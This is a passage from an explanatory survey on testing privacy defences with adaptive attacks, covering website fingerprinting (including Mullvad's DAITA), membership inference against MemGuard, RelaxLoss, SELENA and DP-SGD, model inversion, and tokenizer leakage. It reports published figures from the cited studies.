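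The variety also helped the attacker against other defences. Laserbeak, trained only on the dummies-only ephemeral defences, was 93% accurate against Interspace and 88% accurate against Break-Pad, another padding defence. It was 34% accurate against FRONT and no better than guessing against Tamaraw. When trained only on undefended traffic, Laserbeak was at most 5% accurate against every defence in the study.

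### Sensitivity to tuning

Pulls and colleagues had adjusted most of the defences to suit the traffic from the 95 sites. To see how much this mattered, they ran the defences with the same settings on another dataset, which had 100 visits to the front page of each of 100 sites. After 30 passes of training, the best attack's score rose from 66.4% to 94.0% against RegulaTor, from 26.0% to 56.2% against the ephemeral defence with delays, and from 32.5% to 38.2% against Tamaraw.

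The new dataset had more visits to each page and far fewer pages, which made the attack easier, so some increase in the attacker's success was likely. RegulaTor's much larger loss of protection is probably due to its settings, which depend on the size and timing of bursts in the traffic it was tuned for. The researchers expect ephemeral defences to work better on unfamiliar traffic because a varied population of defences will always include some that suit that traffic.

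Overheads also changed. Tamaraw's delay rose from 73% to 126% on the new dataset. When the simulation limited connection speed, even FRONT delayed pages, because its dummy packets used bandwidth that real packets needed. With the same settings, that delay was 111% on the first dataset and 3% on the second. A designer who reports accuracy and overhead only from the dataset used for tuning may therefore be reporting the best case for both.

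### DAITA

Mullvad, a company that sells a virtual private network (VPN), already offers ephemeral defences as an optional feature called DAITA (Defence Against AI-guided Traffic Analysis). A VPN sends a user's traffic through the company's server, so the internet provider can't see which sites the user visits but can still record the pattern of packets. According to Mullvad's *DAITA*, the feature makes all packets the same size and adds dummy packets in the background and during page loads.

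The first version of DAITA used the same rules for everyone's dummy packets. According to Mullvad's *DAITA version 2 now available on all platforms*, this made it easier for a determined attacker to design an attack. Since version 2, released in March 2025, the server has picked one of thousands of configurations at random for each connection. Mullvad also says version 2 needs about half as many dummy packets for the same protection.

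An attacker could still subscribe, reconnect repeatedly and record traffic under many configurations, which would give her the kind of training data that Pulls and colleagues simulated. They report that thousands of people use the feature every day and that it protects users better than the VPN's basic encryption. But all the accuracies in their paper come from simulations, and they caution that settings chosen for comparing defences have little bearing on which settings suit a working service.

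Their simulations also covered video. Without a defence, the best attack always identified which of 100 films someone was streaming. Against the ephemeral defence with delays, which they hadn't tuned for video, it was right 24.6% of the time. A specialised video defence called Scrambler reduced the attack's accuracy to 1%, the same as guessing, but used about twice as much extra bandwidth. The researchers don't report results for video attacks with infinite training, which had made a large difference for websites.

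An outside test of DAITA had mixed results. Henriksson and Liman (2026), in *Evaluating VPN Defenses Against Video Fingerprinting*, tried an existing attack that compares bursts of traffic with stored fingerprints of known videos. It worked against the ordinary VPN. DAITA sometimes stopped it by disturbing the bursts enough, not by making the packets the same size. An attacker who adapted the fingerprints to DAITA's traffic might do better.

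## When is retraining the same attack not enough?

Retraining helps an attacker only if her classifier's input still contains information about the secret. Against DynaFlow, for example, a network given only packet directions learns almost nothing, however long it trains, so the 2023 re-test used timing instead.

In general, let $O$ be everything an observer can see of the defended data, and let $\phi(O)$ be the part that one attack uses. Retraining at best finds the most accurate classifier for $\phi(O)$, and

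$$\max_h P\big(h(\phi(O)) = s\big) \;\le\; \max_h P\big(h(O) = s\big).$$

The left-hand side can be at chance while the right-hand side is close to 100%. This can easily happen when a designer tunes a defence against one kind of attack, because hiding the information that attack uses often takes less effort than hiding the secret.

### How MemGuard works

A well-studied example is MemGuard (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019), which adds noise to a model's output to prevent membership inference. It tries to fool the attacker's classifier with adversarial perturbations, the kind of small, calculated changes that BANP makes to web traffic. MemGuard applies them to the confidence scores (the list of probabilities the model returns), which the company running the model controls.

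The company first trains its own membership classifier $I$ as a stand-in for the attacker's. When someone submits a record $x$, the company looks for the smallest noise $n$ that leaves $I$ undecided:

$$\min_{n}\; d\big(F(x)+n,\; F(x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I\big(F(x)+n\big) = 0.5, \quad \arg\max_i \big(F(x)_i + n_i\big) = \arg\max_i F(x)_i.$$

Here $F(x)$ is the list of scores, and $d$ measures how much the noise distorts it. The noisy scores must also be valid probabilities. The company then adds the noise with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a budget. The last condition in the formula keeps the model's top answer the same, because Jia and colleagues thought that even a 1% loss of accuracy might be intolerable in fields such as health care.

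The MemGuard paper tested its defence against six neural-network attackers. According to Song and Mittal, four knew nothing about the defence, and the other two expected noise but didn't know how it was chosen. One of those two rounded the scores to one decimal place, which stops working when the noise is large. The other used a training method meant to resist small calculated changes, which works poorly on records outside its training data.

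### What the noise leaves behind

Song and Mittal gave the attacker full knowledge of MemGuard. She could train shadow models, apply the defence to them and use their outputs to set thresholds for some very simple attacks:

| Attack | Location30, no defence | Location30, MemGuard | Texas100, no defence | Texas100, MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best neural network in the original test | 81.1% | 50.1% | 74.0% | 50.3% |
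| Entropy of the scores | 61.6% | 52.1% | 66.6% | 54.6% |
| Confidence in the correct label | 76.3% | 69.1% | 79.0% | 74.1% |
| Whether the top answer is correct | 68.7% | 68.7% | 74.2% | 74.2% |

The attack in the last row guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model classifies it correctly. MemGuard never changes the top answer, so it can't affect this attack at all. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack's accuracy is

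$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{train}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{test}}) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{train}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{test}}).$$

The Texas100 model classified 99.95% of its training records correctly but only 51.77% of new ones. The formula therefore gives 74.1%, very close to the measured figure.

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, regardless of which answer is correct. Even with carefully set thresholds, an attacker who uses only entropy can't distinguish a confident right answer from a confident wrong one. Her accuracy against MemGuard stayed near 50%, while an attacker who also used the correct label reached 69% or more.

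On Texas100, MemGuard reduced the confidence attack's accuracy from 79.0% to 74.1%, which is about what an attack achieves using only the top answer. The noise seems to have hidden nearly all the extra information in the confidence scores.

### Attacks that use only the answer

In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues call this kind of defence *confidence masking*. It hides signs of membership in the confidence scores but has little effect on the predicted labels. They showed that an attacker who sees only labels can do much better than one who just checks whether the predicted label is correct.

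Their attack measures how much a record can change before the model's answer does. Training tends to leave a model's own training records further from its decision boundary, where the answer switches from one label to another. In a simple linear model with weights $w$ and offset $b$, the confidence in a positive answer and the distance to the boundary are

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\top}x+b)}}, \qquad \mathrm{dist}(x) = \frac{w^{\top}x+b}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

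The distance and the score both increase with $w^{\top}x+b$, so an attacker who can measure the distance doesn't need the score. The researchers expected roughly the same to hold for neural networks.

Suppose the records are lists of 600 products that a shopper either did or didn't buy, and the model sorts shoppers into types. The attack has four steps:

1. Train a shadow model on similar records and note which ones it trained on.
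2. Make many copies of each record, flipping each entry with a small probability $p$, and have the shadow model label them.
3. Find the $p$ and the threshold on the share of correctly labelled copies that best separate members from non-members.
4. Make copies of the target record in the same way, submit them to the real model and apply the threshold.

With a threshold of 85%, for example, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data if the real model labels 9,400 of 10,000 copies correctly, and that it wasn't if the model labels only 7,100 correctly.

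Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested this against an especially strong version of MemGuard, which could change the scores in any way that kept the top answer:

| Dataset | Whether the top answer is correct | Confidence attack, no defence | Confidence attack, MemGuard | Noisy copies, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Texas | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
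| Location | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Adult | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

Testers can use the first column to check whether a sophisticated attack is working. If it does much worse than simply checking whether the model was right, the attack has failed, and testers can learn little about privacy from its score. The researchers recommend always running the simple attack for comparison.

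A company could limit the number of queries, but an attacker can open several accounts. With fewer than 100 queries per image, the researchers' attacks on an image classifier still beat the simple attack by 4 percentage points. With about 2,500 queries per image, the best label-only attack matched the confidence attack. That many queries cost about 25 cents on one commercial service.

These experiments used small training sets and models that had memorised much of their data, which makes membership inference easier. *OSLO* (2024) also notes that earlier label-only attacks struggle to find many members when false positives must be rare. The table is therefore strong evidence that MemGuard leaves information exposed, but weaker evidence that an attacker could confidently identify individuals.

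Better training can also weaken one attack while strengthening another. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained an image classifier on shifted copies of its training images, a common way to reduce memorisation. Accuracy on new images rose from 49.7% to 58.7%, and the confidence attack became weaker. But an attack that submitted the same shifted copies became stronger, because the model had learned to recognise them too. This attack did better than the confidence attack had done on the model trained without shifted copies.

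Adversarial regularisation, which trains a model against a simulated attacker, also left the gap between training and test accuracy largely in place. Song and Mittal compared it with stopping an undefended model's training early. On Purchase100, the defended model was 76.6% accurate, and the best attack on it was 59.5% accurate. With early stopping, the figures were 76.4% and 59.2%.

### Gradients

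In federated learning, people or organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant computes and sends a gradient, a long list of numbers that shows how to adjust the model. *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning* (Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues, 2024) tests what an observer can infer from these gradients. In its main comparison of defences, the observer sees gradients computed on batches of 16 records from the Adult dataset and tries to infer a sensitive property that all the records in a batch share.

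An attacker's *advantage* is 0 if she does no better than guessing and 1 if she is always right. Without a defence, it was 0.94. Three defences cut a static attacker's advantage to zero: keeping only the largest 1% of the numbers (gradient pruning), keeping only their signs, and adding a calculated change that fools a particular classifier. But an attacker who knew about the gradient pruning had an advantage of 0.78.

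The adaptive attacker's advantage against the calculated change was 1.00, so the defence made the leak worse. The defender always computes the change from the secret in the same way, so the attacker can learn to recognise the result. Li and colleagues argue that a defence has to reduce how much the released gradient reveals about the secret (the mutual information between them). Shortening the gradient or fooling one classifier doesn't necessarily do that.

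Only DP-SGD, which clips gradients and adds random noise, held the adaptive attacker's advantage close to zero, and this depended on how she compressed the gradients before classifying them. She first used max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each group. When she switched to principal component analysis, which finds the 50 combinations of numbers that vary most, her advantage rose from 0.0001 to 0.82. It took 15 times as much noise to bring it down to 0.06.

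This doesn't contradict the mathematical guarantee, because the original noise was so weak that the guarantee ruled out practically nothing. The first attack's *AUC*, the probability that an attack scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, was also a sign of trouble. It averaged 0.30, while guessing gives 0.5, so reversing the attacker's answers would have raised the AUC to 0.70.

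### InstaHide

Sometimes the attacker can reverse a defence step by step. InstaHide was meant to let people train image classifiers on disguised photos. It blends two private images with several public ones in random proportions, then randomly flips the sign of each pixel value.

In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) attacked InstaHide in three stages. They took the absolute value of every pixel, which cancels the sign flips because $|-v| = |v|$. Next they grouped the encodings that shared a private image. They then treated each group as a set of equations with the private image as the unknown. They could usually read the blending weights from the labels, which InstaHide blends in the same proportions as the images.

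InstaHide's designers had published 5,000 encodings of 100 private images as a challenge, and the attack recovered nearly identical copies of all 100. The attackers trained a neural network for the grouping stage, but a classifier alone would not have recovered the images. Blending in more images made the attack stronger.

### Reconstructing faces

Some attacks have no classifier to retrain. In *model inversion*, the attacker has a copy of a face recognition model and tries to reconstruct the faces of people in its training data. She adjusts the input to an image generator until the model recognises the generated face as her target. She uses the model's gradients to choose these adjustments, and several recent defences make those gradients less useful.

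Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, re-tested nine defences with two simple changes to a standard attack. They made the adjustments ten times larger at the start, and they replaced the loss function, which tells the attacker how close she is. One replacement was

$$L = -\sum_j q_j \log p_j, \qquad q_c = 1 - \alpha + \frac{\alpha}{C}, \qquad q_j = \frac{\alpha}{C} \;\text{ for } j \ne c,$$

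where $p_j$ is the model's probability for person $j$, $c$ is the target and $C$ is the number of people. The gradient with respect to the target's score is $p_c - q_c$. With the ordinary setting, $\alpha = 0$, it fades to nothing as the model becomes certain. With $\alpha = -0.05$, $q_c$ is about 1.05, so the attacker always has something to follow. The researchers took the idea from NegLS, one of the defences they were attacking.

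These are the shares of reconstructed faces that a separate classifier recognised as the target, for one type of network trained on the FaceScrub dataset:

| Defence | Standard attack | Best of the standard and adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |

NegLS looked better than TL-DMI against the standard attack but much worse against the adapted ones. All three defences still gave some protection, since the attack on the undefended model also improved. The increase also depended on the data. On another dataset, CelebA, the figure for NegLS rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%.

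The researchers then kept the reconstructed faces from the standard attack and changed only the classifier used to evaluate them. The new classifier was adversarially trained, which makes it rely less on patterns that people can't see. It recognised 46.3% of the faces from the undefended model, down from 82.3% with the original classifier. For a target model that was also adversarially trained, the figure rose from 43.0% to 90.1%. The undefended model therefore appeared to leak nearly twice as much as the adversarially trained model under the original classifier, but about half as much under the new one.

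Smith and colleagues treat neither judge as definitive. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) found that the usual scoring overestimates the success of these attacks because it counts false positives as successes, and proposes judging them with an AI model that handles both images and text. Whether a reconstructed face resembles someone is partly a matter of judgement, unlike a membership test, which has a definite right answer, so testers should use more than one judge and have people check a sample of the faces.

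### Tokenizers

A tokenizer cuts text into pieces, called tokens, before a language model processes it. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) studies a common type of tokenizer, which builds its list of tokens from strings that occur often in a collection of text. An otherwise rare string may be on the list because one website used it many times, so the list can reveal which websites were in the collection.

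Jain and colleagues tested this on 4,133 websites, half of which had been in the collection. Their attack measures how much of a site's text consists of rare tokens. With a list of 200,000 tokens and no defence, the attack's AUC was 0.875.

One defence deletes the tokens that are most distinctive of the sites in the collection. It cut the attack's AUC to 0.548, barely better than guessing. Re-tuning the same measurements on defended tokenizers raised the AUC to 0.653. Deleting a token also breaks the text that used to match it into smaller pieces, and this fragmentation is a sign that the site was in the collection. A new measurement of the fragmentation raised the AUC to 0.694, so re-tuning alone would have missed part of the leak.

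Another defence randomises the order in which the tokenizer builds its tokens. The AUC stayed at about 0.71 however much randomness was added, because the attack doesn't use the order. A third defence limits how much each site can contribute. It looked nearly perfect with a list of 12,000 tokens, where the AUC was 0.523, but with 200,000 tokens the AUC was 0.725.

The best attack also depended on the measure. Against a defence that deleted tokens with low counts, the new attack had a higher AUC than an older one that counts distinctive tokens. But when false accusations were limited to 1% of non-members, the older attack identified 22% to 31% of members and the new one about 13% to 16%.

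### Finding the assumption

Research on adversarial examples offers a method for designing such attacks. The roles are reversed in that field, where the attacker alters an image to fool a classifier and the defender tries to make the classifier resist. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defences published at leading conferences, although nearly all the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. Many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to change it for the new one.

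One of the 13 defences tries to detect altered images by adding noise and checking how much the classifier's scores change, on the assumption that scores for altered images are less stable. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that existing attacks produced images that were either unusually close to the decision boundary or classified with unusually high confidence, and the defence could detect both. They instead altered each image until its scores matched those of a normal image from another class. The designers had reported detecting 71% of attacks, but the defence detected only 17% of these new images, and none after the researchers also made the scores match when noise was added.

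Another defence relies on attackers needing gradients, and makes the classifier's output jump so erratically that gradients are useless. The researchers averaged the gradients over 20,000 random changes to the image, which smoothed out the jumps. The classifier's accuracy under attack fell from a reported 50% to 0.16%.

Their procedure carries over to privacy defences with few changes:

1. Read the paper and the code, and write down what must be true for the defence to work.
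2. Work out which part of the defence provides the protection, and ignore the rest at first.
3. Build the simplest attack that would succeed if the assumption were false.
4. Check that the attack is optimising the right thing, so that a perfect score would actually reveal the secret.
5. If it fails, find out why before making it more complicated.

A good first place to look for weaknesses in a privacy defence is whatever its designers promised to leave unchanged. MemGuard has to preserve the model's top answer, and WTF-PAD has to deliver every real packet without delay. These constraints keep the data or service useful, but an attacker can also use them to work out which information the defence can't remove.

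No single attack worked against all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adapting attacks to defences cannot be automated. A tester therefore needs to design at least one attack for the particular defence, as well as running the standard ones.

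## Whose privacy should be measured, and against which baseline?

A tester who adapts a strong attack to the defence can still reach the wrong conclusion if she averages the results over everyone when only a few people are badly exposed, or if she compares the defence with a weak baseline. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, found both mistakes in tests of membership inference defences, along with attacks that were weak or not adapted.

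### A defence that exposes one person

In a poster for their paper, Aerni and colleagues ask the reader to choose between two defences. The first leaks 2% of everybody's data, while the second leaks 1% on average, including all of the reader's own data. They point out that an average-case test would rate the second defence twice as private.

The paper gives an extreme example of this, a defence called "name and shame". It outputs 1 if one particular person's record is in the training data and 0 if it isn't, and uses nothing else from the data.

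Nobody would use this as a model, but it passes the usual tests. If $D$ contains all the records in the test, members and non-members, then any attack satisfies

$$\mathrm{TPR} \le \mathrm{FPR} + \frac{1}{|D|},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With 50,000 records, the attacker beats guessing by at most 0.002 percentage points. The tester can make the defence look even better by adding more records, although the person it names never has any privacy.

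The true positive rate at a low false positive rate measures how many people an attacker can identify with confidence, not how likely she is to identify the person most at risk.

### The likelihood ratio attack

To measure the risk to one record, a tester needs an attack that sets a separate confidence threshold for each record. A model may be 99% confident about a clear photo of a plane whether or not it trained on that photo. If it is 85% confident that a photo of a bird shows a plane, it probably trained on that photo with the wrong label. An attacker who applies one threshold to both photos will flag the plane first, even though the bird is more likely to have been in the training data.

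The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced, corrects for this in four steps:

1. Train many shadow models on random parts of the data, so that each record is in the training data of some models and not of others.
2. For the target record, take the probability $p$ that each shadow model gives to the record's label, and convert it to a score $s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. These scores roughly follow a bell curve.
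3. Fit one normal distribution to the scores from models that trained on the record and another to the scores from models that didn't.
4. Compute the score $s^*$ that the real model gives the record, and compare how well the two distributions explain it:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s^*;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s^*;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}.$$

The attacker guesses "member" when $\Lambda$ is above a threshold. If both distributions were exactly right, no other test based on this score could find more members at the same false positive rate.

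Suppose that shadow models trained on the mislabelled bird typically give "plane" a probability of 90%, and those trained without it typically give 5%. If both standard deviations are 1, a real model that gives 85% has a $\Lambda$ of about 50,000. For the clear photo, suppose the typical probabilities are 99.5% for models trained on it and 99% for the others. A real model that gives 99% then has a $\Lambda$ of about 0.8, which is almost no evidence either way.

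Carlini and colleagues reported that LiRA identified ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false positive rates.

### The most exposed image

Aerni and colleagues used LiRA to compare average and individual risk on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes. They had 20,000 undefended models, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 training images. They used 64 of these models as shadow models and attacked the rest.

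The attack identified 4% of members when all the images were pooled and false accusations were allowed against 0.1% of non-members. Each image then got its own threshold, which limited false accusations to at most 0.1% of the models that hadn't trained on that image. With these thresholds, the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most exposed image.

The most exposed images included people labelled "truck", a boat on land and a bird sitting on a car. A model can't work out such labels from other images, so it has to memorise them. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) similarly found that records far from the centre of their class are especially vulnerable, even in models that don't overfit.

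### Canaries

Few testers can train 20,000 models for every defence. But measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% on a single record takes thousands of models, because an attack with that rate raises, on average, only one false alarm per thousand models that weren't trained on the record.

Aerni and colleagues get enough data from 64 models by testing 500 canaries, which are records inserted to stand in for the most exposed record. Each canary goes into the training data of a random half of the models, and the other 49,500 images go into all of them. They attack each model in turn, using the other 63 as shadow models. This produces 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1% allows 16 false positives.

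The method works only if the canaries are about as exposed as the most exposed real record. With 500 random images as canaries, the attack would again identify about 4%. With the 500 most exposed images, it identified only 63%, because the risk falls quickly after the first few images. With 500 images given random wrong labels, the result was close to the 99.9% for the single most exposed image.

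Canaries also must not make one another easier to learn. If a tester inserted 500 photos of boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land and could fit each photo with less memorisation. Random wrong labels avoid this problem because they have no pattern to learn.

### Five defences tested again

The researchers rebuilt five defences and tuned their privacy settings, where they had any, for the most privacy at an accuracy of at least 88%. Four were published privacy defences. The fifth, self-supervised learning, is a training method that wasn't designed as a defence, and they tested two versions of it, SimCLR and MoCo. The table shows the share of members identified at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

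| Defence | Ordinary images, standard LiRA | Canaries, adapted attack | Type of canary | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 2.1% | 28.5% | Wrong labels | 88.0% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 5.8% | 40.6% | Photos from another collection | 88.1% |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% | Wrong labels, with duplicates | 92.9% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 2.0% | 65.0% | Photos from another collection | 88.4% |
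| Data-free distillation | 1.3% | 72.2% | Wrong labels | 91.8% |
| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% | Wrong labels | 88.6% |

On ordinary images, data-free distillation looked best and SELENA worst. On canaries, data-free distillation had the second-highest leakage and did worse than SELENA. The researchers used LiRA in both tests for SELENA, RelaxLoss and data-free distillation, so the increase in measured leakage comes from measuring different records.

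**HAMP** trains a model to be less confident, then replaces its confidence scores with random ones that keep the same ranking. The top answer stays the same, so the researchers used a label-only attack, which relies on that answer alone. They submitted 18 shifted or flipped copies of each image, noted which ones the model classified correctly and trained a simple classifier on the pattern. On ordinary images, this attack was nearly three times as successful as standard LiRA. HAMP leaked the least on canaries in the table, but a better attack might find more. With the random scores switched off, LiRA identified more than twice as many canaries as the label-only attack.

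**RelaxLoss** tries to make training records look more like new ones by keeping the model's average error on them from falling too low. The designer picks a target $\alpha$. When the error $L$ on a batch of records is at least $\alpha$, training proceeds normally. When it is lower, the method alternates between two steps: in some rounds it moves the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction that increases the error,

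$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, and in others it evens out the probabilities of the wrong labels.

Chen, Yu and Fritz (2022) had tested *RelaxLoss* against adaptive attackers by giving them shadow models trained with the same defence and settings. On one CIFAR-10 network, this raised the best attack's accuracy from 50.0%, no better than guessing, to 56.0%. On a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy rose to 84.2%, compared with 97.5% without the defence.

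But these were average accuracies, and the attacks used the same threshold for every record. Chen and colleagues had left out an attack with a separate threshold for each record because it took more computing and had brought little or no improvement. Aerni and colleagues used mislabelled canaries and separate thresholds, and identified 74.1% of members without designing a new attack.

SELENA trains 25 "teacher" models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model then learns to imitate their answers, using for each record only the teachers that didn't train on it. SELENA's designers proved that the teachers' combined answer to a query about a record leaks nothing about whether that record was in the training data.

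The proof doesn't cover similar records. Suppose the data contain two nearly identical photos of a cat, one labelled "dog". Teachers that trained on the mislabelled photo will tend to call the other one a dog too, and the final model learns this from them. Mislabelled canaries alone gave a rate of 13.8%, and adding a duplicate of each raised it to 52.7%. Each duplicate was in the training data only half the time, which explains why the rate was close to 50%. When the duplicates were always present, the rate was 99.7%.

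SELENA's designers thought such pairs were unlikely in practice, but Aerni and colleagues found some in CIFAR-10, including two closely matching birds, one of which is labelled "airplane". They found no pairs in which both images were mislabelled, so the 99.7% figure is less realistic.

**Data-free distillation** trains a teacher on the private data, then trains a second model only on synthetic images that the teacher has labelled. Some earlier papers argued that this is private because the synthetic images don't look like the real ones. The second model is never trained on the canaries or their wrong labels, yet the attack identified 72.2% of the canaries. The researchers left the explanation to later work.

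**Self-supervised learning** first trains an encoder on unlabelled images to produce similar vectors for two altered copies of the same image. A simple classifier then learns the labels from these vectors. Standard LiRA uses the classifier's confidence, but most of the memorisation happens in the encoder. The adapted attack therefore makes two altered copies of the target image, measures how similar their vectors are, and averages the similarity over six tries. This average tends to be higher for training images.

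Wrong labels don't affect the encoder, so the researchers used unusual images as canaries instead. They took 500 photos from a different collection, each from a different class. These results assume the attacker has a copy of the encoder, so they are hard to compare with the rest of the table. On ordinary images, an attacker who could only query the finished SimCLR model identified 7.1% of members.

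The researchers checked only on undefended models that the canaries were as exposed as the most exposed real image. They chose the canaries for each defence by reasoning about how it works, so a real CIFAR-10 image may be more or less exposed than the table suggests.

### DP-SGD without a useful guarantee

All these leaks might be the price of an accurate model. To find out, Aerni and colleagues needed a strong rival, and they chose DP-SGD. It limits the influence of each record $i$ by clipping its gradient $g_i$ to a maximum length $C$, then adds random noise $z$:

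$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left( \sum_{i} g_i \min\!\Big(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\Big) + \sigma C z \right).$$

Here $B$ is the number of records in a batch and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. With enough noise, the method has a mathematical guarantee, and the number $\varepsilon$ measures its strength. An $\varepsilon$ of about 1 is strong, and researchers often accept values up to 8.

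Designers usually compare a new defence with a version of DP-SGD that has a moderate guarantee and low accuracy. None of the original tests of the five defences included a version of DP-SGD that was more than 80% accurate on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues consider this comparison unfair, because the new defences have no guarantee. A defence that gives up the guarantee for accuracy should be compared with a version of DP-SGD that does the same.

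Chen and colleagues had already done this to some extent. They used so little noise that $\varepsilon$ was, in their words, "meaninglessly large", and found RelaxLoss about 16% more accurate than DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 at similar levels of privacy. But they had used the original form of DP-SGD. Aerni and colleagues added later improvements, such as using eight altered copies of each image and averaging the model's weights over the course of training. They then tested three versions with different amounts of noise, and for each one reported the highest rate that LiRA achieved on any of three types of canary:

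| Model | Noise $\sigma$ | $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy | Ordinary images | Canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 0.2 | about 3,600 | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 0.00625 | about 180 million | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 0.003125 | about 1.1 billion | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
| No defence | – | – | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |

The guarantee rules out practically nothing at any of these values of $\varepsilon$. Yet at about 88% accuracy, DP-SGD leaked 2.7%, compared with 28.5% for HAMP, 74.1% for RelaxLoss and 40.6% or more for self-supervised learning. Clipping may explain part of this, because it limits the large gradients that unusual records tend to have, and those records would otherwise have the most influence.

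The comparison with SELENA and data-free distillation is less clear. The 91.1% accurate version of DP-SGD leaked less than a fifth as much as either, but both were more accurate. When the researchers tried to raise DP-SGD's accuracy to 92%, they reached only 91.8%, and its leak rose to 63.2%. This made it only slightly more private than data-free distillation, and worse than SELENA on both privacy and accuracy. It may be impossible to protect the most unusual records at this level of accuracy, since a model may have to memorise some rare examples to classify similar ones correctly.

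DP-SGD also had some advantages in this comparison. It benefited from years of improvements, while the researchers trained HAMP and RelaxLoss as in the original papers, without altered copies of the images. Updated versions of those two might do better.

DP-SGD's low scores also depend on how strong the attack is. Aerni and colleagues knew of no adapted attack that beats LiRA when the attacker sees only the finished model. In federated learning, where the attacker sees gradients, Li and colleagues had found that DP-SGD with weak noise failed once the attacker compressed the gradients differently.

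### Later tests

Later work has found two flaws in the usual way of running LiRA. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, point out that testers draw the training data for all their models from one limited collection. The models therefore resemble one another more than they would if each had fresh data. If each model trains on $N$ of $N_+$ available records, the variance of a record's scores is roughly

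$$\sigma^2_{\text{observed}} \approx \sigma^2_{\text{true}} \left(1 - \frac{N}{N_+}\right).$$

When each model trains on half of the collection, the variance of the scores is about half of what it should be. The gap between members' and non-members' scores then looks about 1.4 times as wide relative to their spread, so the attack seems more successful than it is. The full correction can overshoot, because some of the variation comes from randomness in training, which the formula doesn't cover.

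The other flaw is pooling scores from many records under one threshold. A pooled false positive rate of 0.1% is an average, and the rate for some records may be much higher. Jälkö and colleagues found that pooling overstated the average leak and could change which defence looked more private. They fix this by measuring each score in standard deviations from the record's average score under models that didn't train on it.

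Both flaws could affect the re-test of the five defences. Aerni and colleagues found that keeping 49,500 images fixed made little difference, but every version of their check used images from the same collection. The flaws are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 2.7% and 28.5%, but they could easily reverse the order of RelaxLoss and data-free distillation, which were two percentage points apart.

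The gap between RelaxLoss and DP-SGD has since appeared on other data. In *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) used 500 mislabelled canaries and 64 models on each of three image collections. They used a version of LiRA that fits only the scores of models that didn't train on the record, which Jälkö and colleagues had shown avoids the pooling problem. It identified 69% to 98% of members with RelaxLoss and 4% to 14% with DP-SGD. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the 2024 study, so this isn't a fully independent check.

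Rita and colleagues were mainly interested in models that are too expensive to train 64 times. Their new attack replaces shadow models with similar images, or "neighbours". It asks the target model about images that resemble the canary, and uses the scores to estimate how the model would treat the canary if it had never seen it. The strongest version makes the neighbours with an image generator and scores them on a copy of the model saved early in training, which the model's owner would have but an outsider usually wouldn't. These are the results on CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

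| Attack | No defence | RelaxLoss | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older attack without shadow models | 23.4% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Neighbours | 85.0% | 21.5% | 2.5% |
| LiRA | 97.0% | 69.2% | 12.2% |

Good canaries don't make up for a weak attack. All three attacks targeted the same kind of canary, but a tester who used only the older attack would have found RelaxLoss and DP-SGD almost equally private.

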